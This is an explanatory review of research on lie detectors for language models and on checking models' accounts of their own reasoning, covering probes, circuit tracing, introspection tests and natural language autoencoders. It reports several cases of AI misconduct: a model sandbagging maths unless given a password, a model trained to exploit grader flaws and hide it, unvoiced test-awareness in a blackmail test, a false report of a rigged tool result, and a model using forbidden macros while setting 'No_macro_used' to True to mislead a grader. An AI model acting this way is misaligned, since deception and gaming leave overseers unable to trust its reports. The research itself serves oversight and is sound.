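To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need replies that they know are lies. This means showing that the model believes something other than what it said, which is itself lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that a test can therefore include only lies that some existing method can identify. As a result, tests may leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

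Many existing model organisms may be denying their secrets by reflex rather than lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight organisms and concluded that none came with strong enough evidence that the model believed its secret. One earlier organism, trained to treat the user as a woman, still assumed the user was male in 23% of cases on new questions.

The researchers tested some of their own model organisms on tasks that depend on the secret without asking about it. For example, they asked for a French translation of a first-person sentence about a trip to the bakery, in which the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The newer of the two Qwen versions showed the trained belief in 78% of such cases and the older one in 60%. This is evidence that the belief extends beyond the training examples, but it doesn't show that the belief was active during each lie.

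Confessions are a poor substitute because models also make false ones. Llama 3.3 70B, the base model for many published model organisms, admitted to four habits it had never been trained to have when asked about them, on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Wang and colleagues trained a Claude model to fail at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. When a simulated user challenged it, the model conceded 77% of its wrong solutions, but also 40% of its correct ones.

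The answers marked as correct in a test can also be wrong. *Liars' Bench* takes its hazardous questions from an existing test, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that roughly a third of that test's items have faulty answers. Cooney and colleagues had a model without the usual refusals review the answers marked as correct in one of the benchmark's datasets. The model disagreed with the marked answer for 34% of Llama's supposed lies and 13% of its supposedly honest replies. The reviewing model also makes mistakes, and Cooney and colleagues do not know how much the faulty answers affect published results.

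How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that a lie detector can serve as one audit tool among several, where it can help even if it picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying. An auditor who follows up each flag with other methods can tolerate many errors. The strong hope is that a detector can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that it does not believe it has a certain goal.

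Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach. Even on prompted lies, their best single-layer probe for GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. The doubtful labels are as serious an obstacle to claiming 95% confidence as the detector's own errors.

### What activations add to the text

Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, so it is worthwhile only if it works better than methods that need only text. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the contest that EleutherAI entered, allows a fairly direct comparison. Black-box teams could question the suspect model and use Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, as a trusted judge. White-box teams could also read the suspect model's activations and output probabilities.

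EleutherAI's text-only method first hides the suspect's reply and asks the judge to answer the question itself. The judge then lists the factual claims in the reply and decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive. It makes this decision twice, with the order of the options swapped. The method had a mean AUROC of 0.926 on the contest's validation data, and EleutherAI's white-box version had 0.945. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day scored roughly 0.95 and 0.97.

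Activations may account for little of that small gain. EleutherAI's main addition was to show the suspect its own transcript, ask whether the reply was honest, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It used a probe only on transcripts with tool use in which the judge had found no factual claim to check. When EleutherAI later ran its remaining probes on a wider set of tests, each scored below chance on at least one.

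Probes did better on the contest's held-out data than those results might suggest. Al Zami and colleagues scored several detectors on eight of the ten held-out datasets. An ordinary probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.784 and would have come fifth among 30 published entries. A more elaborate detector of their own, built without labelled lies, averaged 0.657 and would have come sixteenth. The winner of the white-box track used the suspect model's judgement of its own transcript.

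Text alone can even help detect false denials of knowledge. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave every question the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three judge models separated lies from honest denials with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82, because models trained on similar text tend to know similar things. The questions differ from those of Al Zami and colleagues, so the scores are not directly comparable. But a probe that scores 0.8 on identically worded denials may not be using information found only in the activations.

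Anthropic's studies also favour simple questioning. Wang and colleagues tested Claude models in five settings, three of which used models trained to lie or to conceal what they knew. Asking each model whether its own transcript contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and first fine-tuning the model on examples of honest confession raised this to 0.88. The researchers gave up on truth probes after poor early results. In one setting, however, their best result came from an internal signal, a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for "correct multiple-choice answer" that perfectly separated lies from honest answers to multiple-choice questions.

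In their 2026 study, Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Qwen3-235B, a larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a prompt and no extra training. GPT-5 produced the labels by reading the transcripts with additional information. This may favour detectors that also judge from text.

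These results show that activations add little on the lies researchers can currently collect and label. Many of those lies concern facts that another model can check, or come from models that will admit to them in a different context. Wang and colleagues did not try hard to train models that would defend their lies consistently, and EleutherAI suspects that current labelling methods cannot produce lies that only a model's internals reveal. Activations would matter most for such lies, but no one has yet tested how well probes detect them.

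### Training on the detector's verdict

A developer might also want to use a lie detector during training, by rewarding replies that it scores as honest. Wang and colleagues say the detector would then have to stay accurate as the model is trained against it, but they did not test whether it does. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their model organisms against a detector either.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to help label the answers that a model learned from. Training produced honest models when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Models also stayed mostly honest when they learned from a fixed set of answers instead of generating new ones during training. Under other conditions, this training can produce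 models that evade the detector.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has also used probe signals in training. Its 2026 work is meant to stop models from cheating on tasks, not from lying, and the company tested it only on small models.

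## Checking what a model says about its own reasoning

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares a model's account of how it did a sum with a trace of what the network computed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

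The researchers found that the network instead used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other computed that the last digit had to be 5. Together, these give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

### How circuit tracing finds the paths

The neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the layers that process information at each token, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable concept. To see what the features involved in addition respond to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

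For a single prompt, researchers then draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each active feature contributes to later ones. Each contribution is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 give a contribution of 0.8. A full graph can have millions of arrows. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in detail in *Circuit Tracing*. They typically remove nine in ten of a graph's nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about a fifth.

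In the graph for 36 + 59, one path runs from a feature for adding "something near 57" to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and then to a feature for a sum near 92. A separate path runs from a feature for a number ending in 9 to the 6-and-9 feature, and then to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where the model gave its false account.

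The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test such hypotheses, researchers change features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues tested the 6-and-9 feature on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number and the journal's founding date imply a year ending in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to work out last digits, although the test was not on 36 + 59.

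The substitute model used in tracing does not cover attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, so a graph can show what information moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. They add correction terms to make the two match on the prompt being studied, but nobody can interpret those terms, and the two models could still produce the same output through different mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

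These gaps matter most when a graph lacks a step that the model claims to have taken. Haiku once claimed to have used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423. It had no calculator, so the claim was false. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

A graph is more informative when it shows that the model reached its answer differently from how it said it did. In another prompt, a user suggested that five times the same cosine was 4. Haiku worked backwards, dividing the 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine it had computed. Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" made 0.8 less likely, and when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match.

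### Whether models have access to their own processing

Haiku's false account is not necessarily a lie, because Haiku may have had no access to the process it described. The same may be true of the models that did not mention the star beside an answer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process.

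To test for such access, researchers need to know what is in the activations and keep it out of the text the model reads. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, the addition study's lead author, did this by adding the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread" while the model was doing something unrelated, then asking whether it noticed anything unusual. Brodsky reports in *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts* that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 appeared to notice about one time in five.

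A model could still answer correctly in this test without introspection. For example, a planted "bread" pattern makes a model more likely to write about bread, so it might name the concept without having detected anything. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, cites a 2025 analysis by Morris and Plunkett, who concluded that most tests of introspection cannot rule out such shortcuts and that Lindsey's design comes closest to doing so.

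The same post reports that Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test on large open models in 2026. Their models could detect that something was wrong but could not identify the planted concept. Detecting a disturbance and identifying it therefore seem to be separate abilities, and a model that can do only the first cannot give a reliable account of its reasoning. The post's own attempt on Llama 3.1 405B varied the layer and the strength of the planted pattern, and found no case that met Lindsey's definition of introspection.

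Even a model's apparent noticing of a planted pattern may have a simpler cause. Planting the pattern disrupts the model's output, which might make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Another post, *Introspection or entropy?*, checks whether the shift towards "yes" also appears on factual questions unrelated to the planted concept, and concludes that current open models fail this check.

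Claude is a different model, so these failures on open models do not refute the result for it. But even in that result, Claude failed to notice about four in five planted concepts. Researchers had also added these patterns themselves, and an added pattern may be easier or harder to report than a step in ordinary arithmetic.

### Explanations that predict behaviour

A model's explanation can be useful even if it does not describe the steps the network took. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. In one of its seven datasets, a model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then guesses what the first would decide about a patient whose profile differs in at most two respects. It guesses once without the explanation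 and once with it.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, Mayne and colleagues found gains between 11% and 37%, averaged over five predictors. The predictors' accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

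The researchers also gave the predictor explanations from other models that had given the same answer, to check whether any sensible explanation would help as much. The model's own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The result fits poorly with the view that models have no access to their own reasoning, although knowing which factors affect a decision requires much less than knowing the steps of a calculation.

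Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. The overall pattern suggests that the models aren't trying to hide a bias. In the income prediction task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two cases differed in education, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggle to put into words how they use the most relevant factors.

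This test checks an explanation against the model's behaviour, so it would not catch Haiku's false account of addition. Someone who believed that Haiku carries the one would still predict its correct answers, because carrying gives the same sums as the parallel paths. Predictive tests therefore suit claims about what a decision depends on, such as "I ruled this out because of her age". An examiner still has to look at the computation to check whether the model followed the steps it describes.

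### Turning activations into words

Lindsey and colleagues say that it takes one to two hours to get an overall picture from a graph, and longer to verify it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool whose output people can read directly. The output describes what an activation vector (the activations at one token and layer) represents, but not the steps that produced it.

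A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original vector from the description alone. Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to reduce the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small distance.

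This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from that style.

The fraction of variance explained measures how well an NLA works. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's error to the error from always guessing the average vector. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The paper's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

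NLA descriptions often contain false details. In one case, the NLA described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle that does not appear in it. Broad themes were more often correct than specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once. The researchers could check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no comparable way to check claims about the model's thinking.

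An experiment with a deliberately misaligned model offers a partial test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with an NLA identified the cause more often than agents without one, and could do so without seeing any training data. However, the output of NLAs trained on a later layer included specific habits, such as adding chocolate, but did not show that the model represented its behaviour as exploiting flaws. A goal that is missing from an NLA's output may still be represented at another layer of the model.

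### Suspicion that the model did not voice

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its written reasoning did not mention that the scenario might be a test. But the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

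To measure how common this was, the researchers took transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They chose 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript and had a language model judge whether the NLA's description of each token showed awareness of being evaluated. If any description did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model being evaluated never voiced any suspicion.

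For comparison, 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat 4% as the approximate noise level, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. Grading errors also add up, because a single flagged token is enough for a transcript to count as aware. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. Rates just above 5% are therefore weak evidence of awareness.

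The method can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, the model's responses expressed suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because only 50 tokens were sampled from each response of several thousand. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the expressed suspicion did not mention it.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for changes that should accompany that belief. Measured awareness was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when they added an activation pattern associated with being tested and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within noise. These checks do not rely on the NLA's training objective, but the same research team ran them, not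 an outside auditor.

The NLA's description concerns something Opus 4.6 left unsaid. It does not contradict the model's answer, because the model did not say it believed the blackmail scenario was real. An examiner could get a claim to check by asking the model afterwards whether it had thought it was being tested. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the model might answer dishonestly, or might infer from the whole conversation something it had not represented while responding. In the second case, a sincere "yes" would not show that the model had suspected a test earlier.

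### The objection to reconstruction as a test

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation vector, not that the description is true or explains what the activations do in the network. For example, if a verbaliser always wrote "the user is angry" for prompts in capital letters, the reconstructor could learn to recover the right vectors from that false sentence.

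They apply this argument to the results for Opus 4.6. Evaluation prompts tend to look artificial and follow familiar formats, and making them more realistic removes some of those signs. A model that represented only "this prompt looks artificial" would therefore produce much the same changes as one that believed it was being tested. When researchers add the pattern for being tested, the NLA can detect it, but this doesn't show that the model held that belief in the original transcripts.

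Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They write that the verbaliser could infer things the activations do not contain, and they recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses to test with other methods. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the technical paper is careful, and direct some of their criticism at Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes the tool as "turning Claude's thoughts into text".

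Experiments that edit the descriptions provide the best evidence against a purely negative reading. In one, a system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

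So the description captured something that affects the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld accept the causal connection, but say that the activations might represent the instructions in the prompt instead of a belief about the reward. Either finding is useful to an auditor who wants to know why the model gave an even number, but the difference matters when trying to show that the model lied about its reasons.

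### Internal checks on released models

Developers have only recently begun to check models' accounts of their reasoning before release. In the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The later audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview used NLAs to investigate particular cases of suspicious behaviour.

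In the Opus 4.6 audit, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed that this earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy as it answered, rather than having planned to deceive.

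Mythos Preview made an explicit false claim in a training task that prohibited macros. It used a macro anyway and set a variable in its script called "No_macro_used" to "True". Anyone who read the script could see the contradiction. The NLA added evidence of a motive, because its descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. There was no similar evidence of a motive for the false account of addition or the silence about the blackmail test.

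Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to include NLA checks for unvoiced suspicion in later audits. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation vector it describes, so checking a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens, and auditors have to choose which parts to examine.
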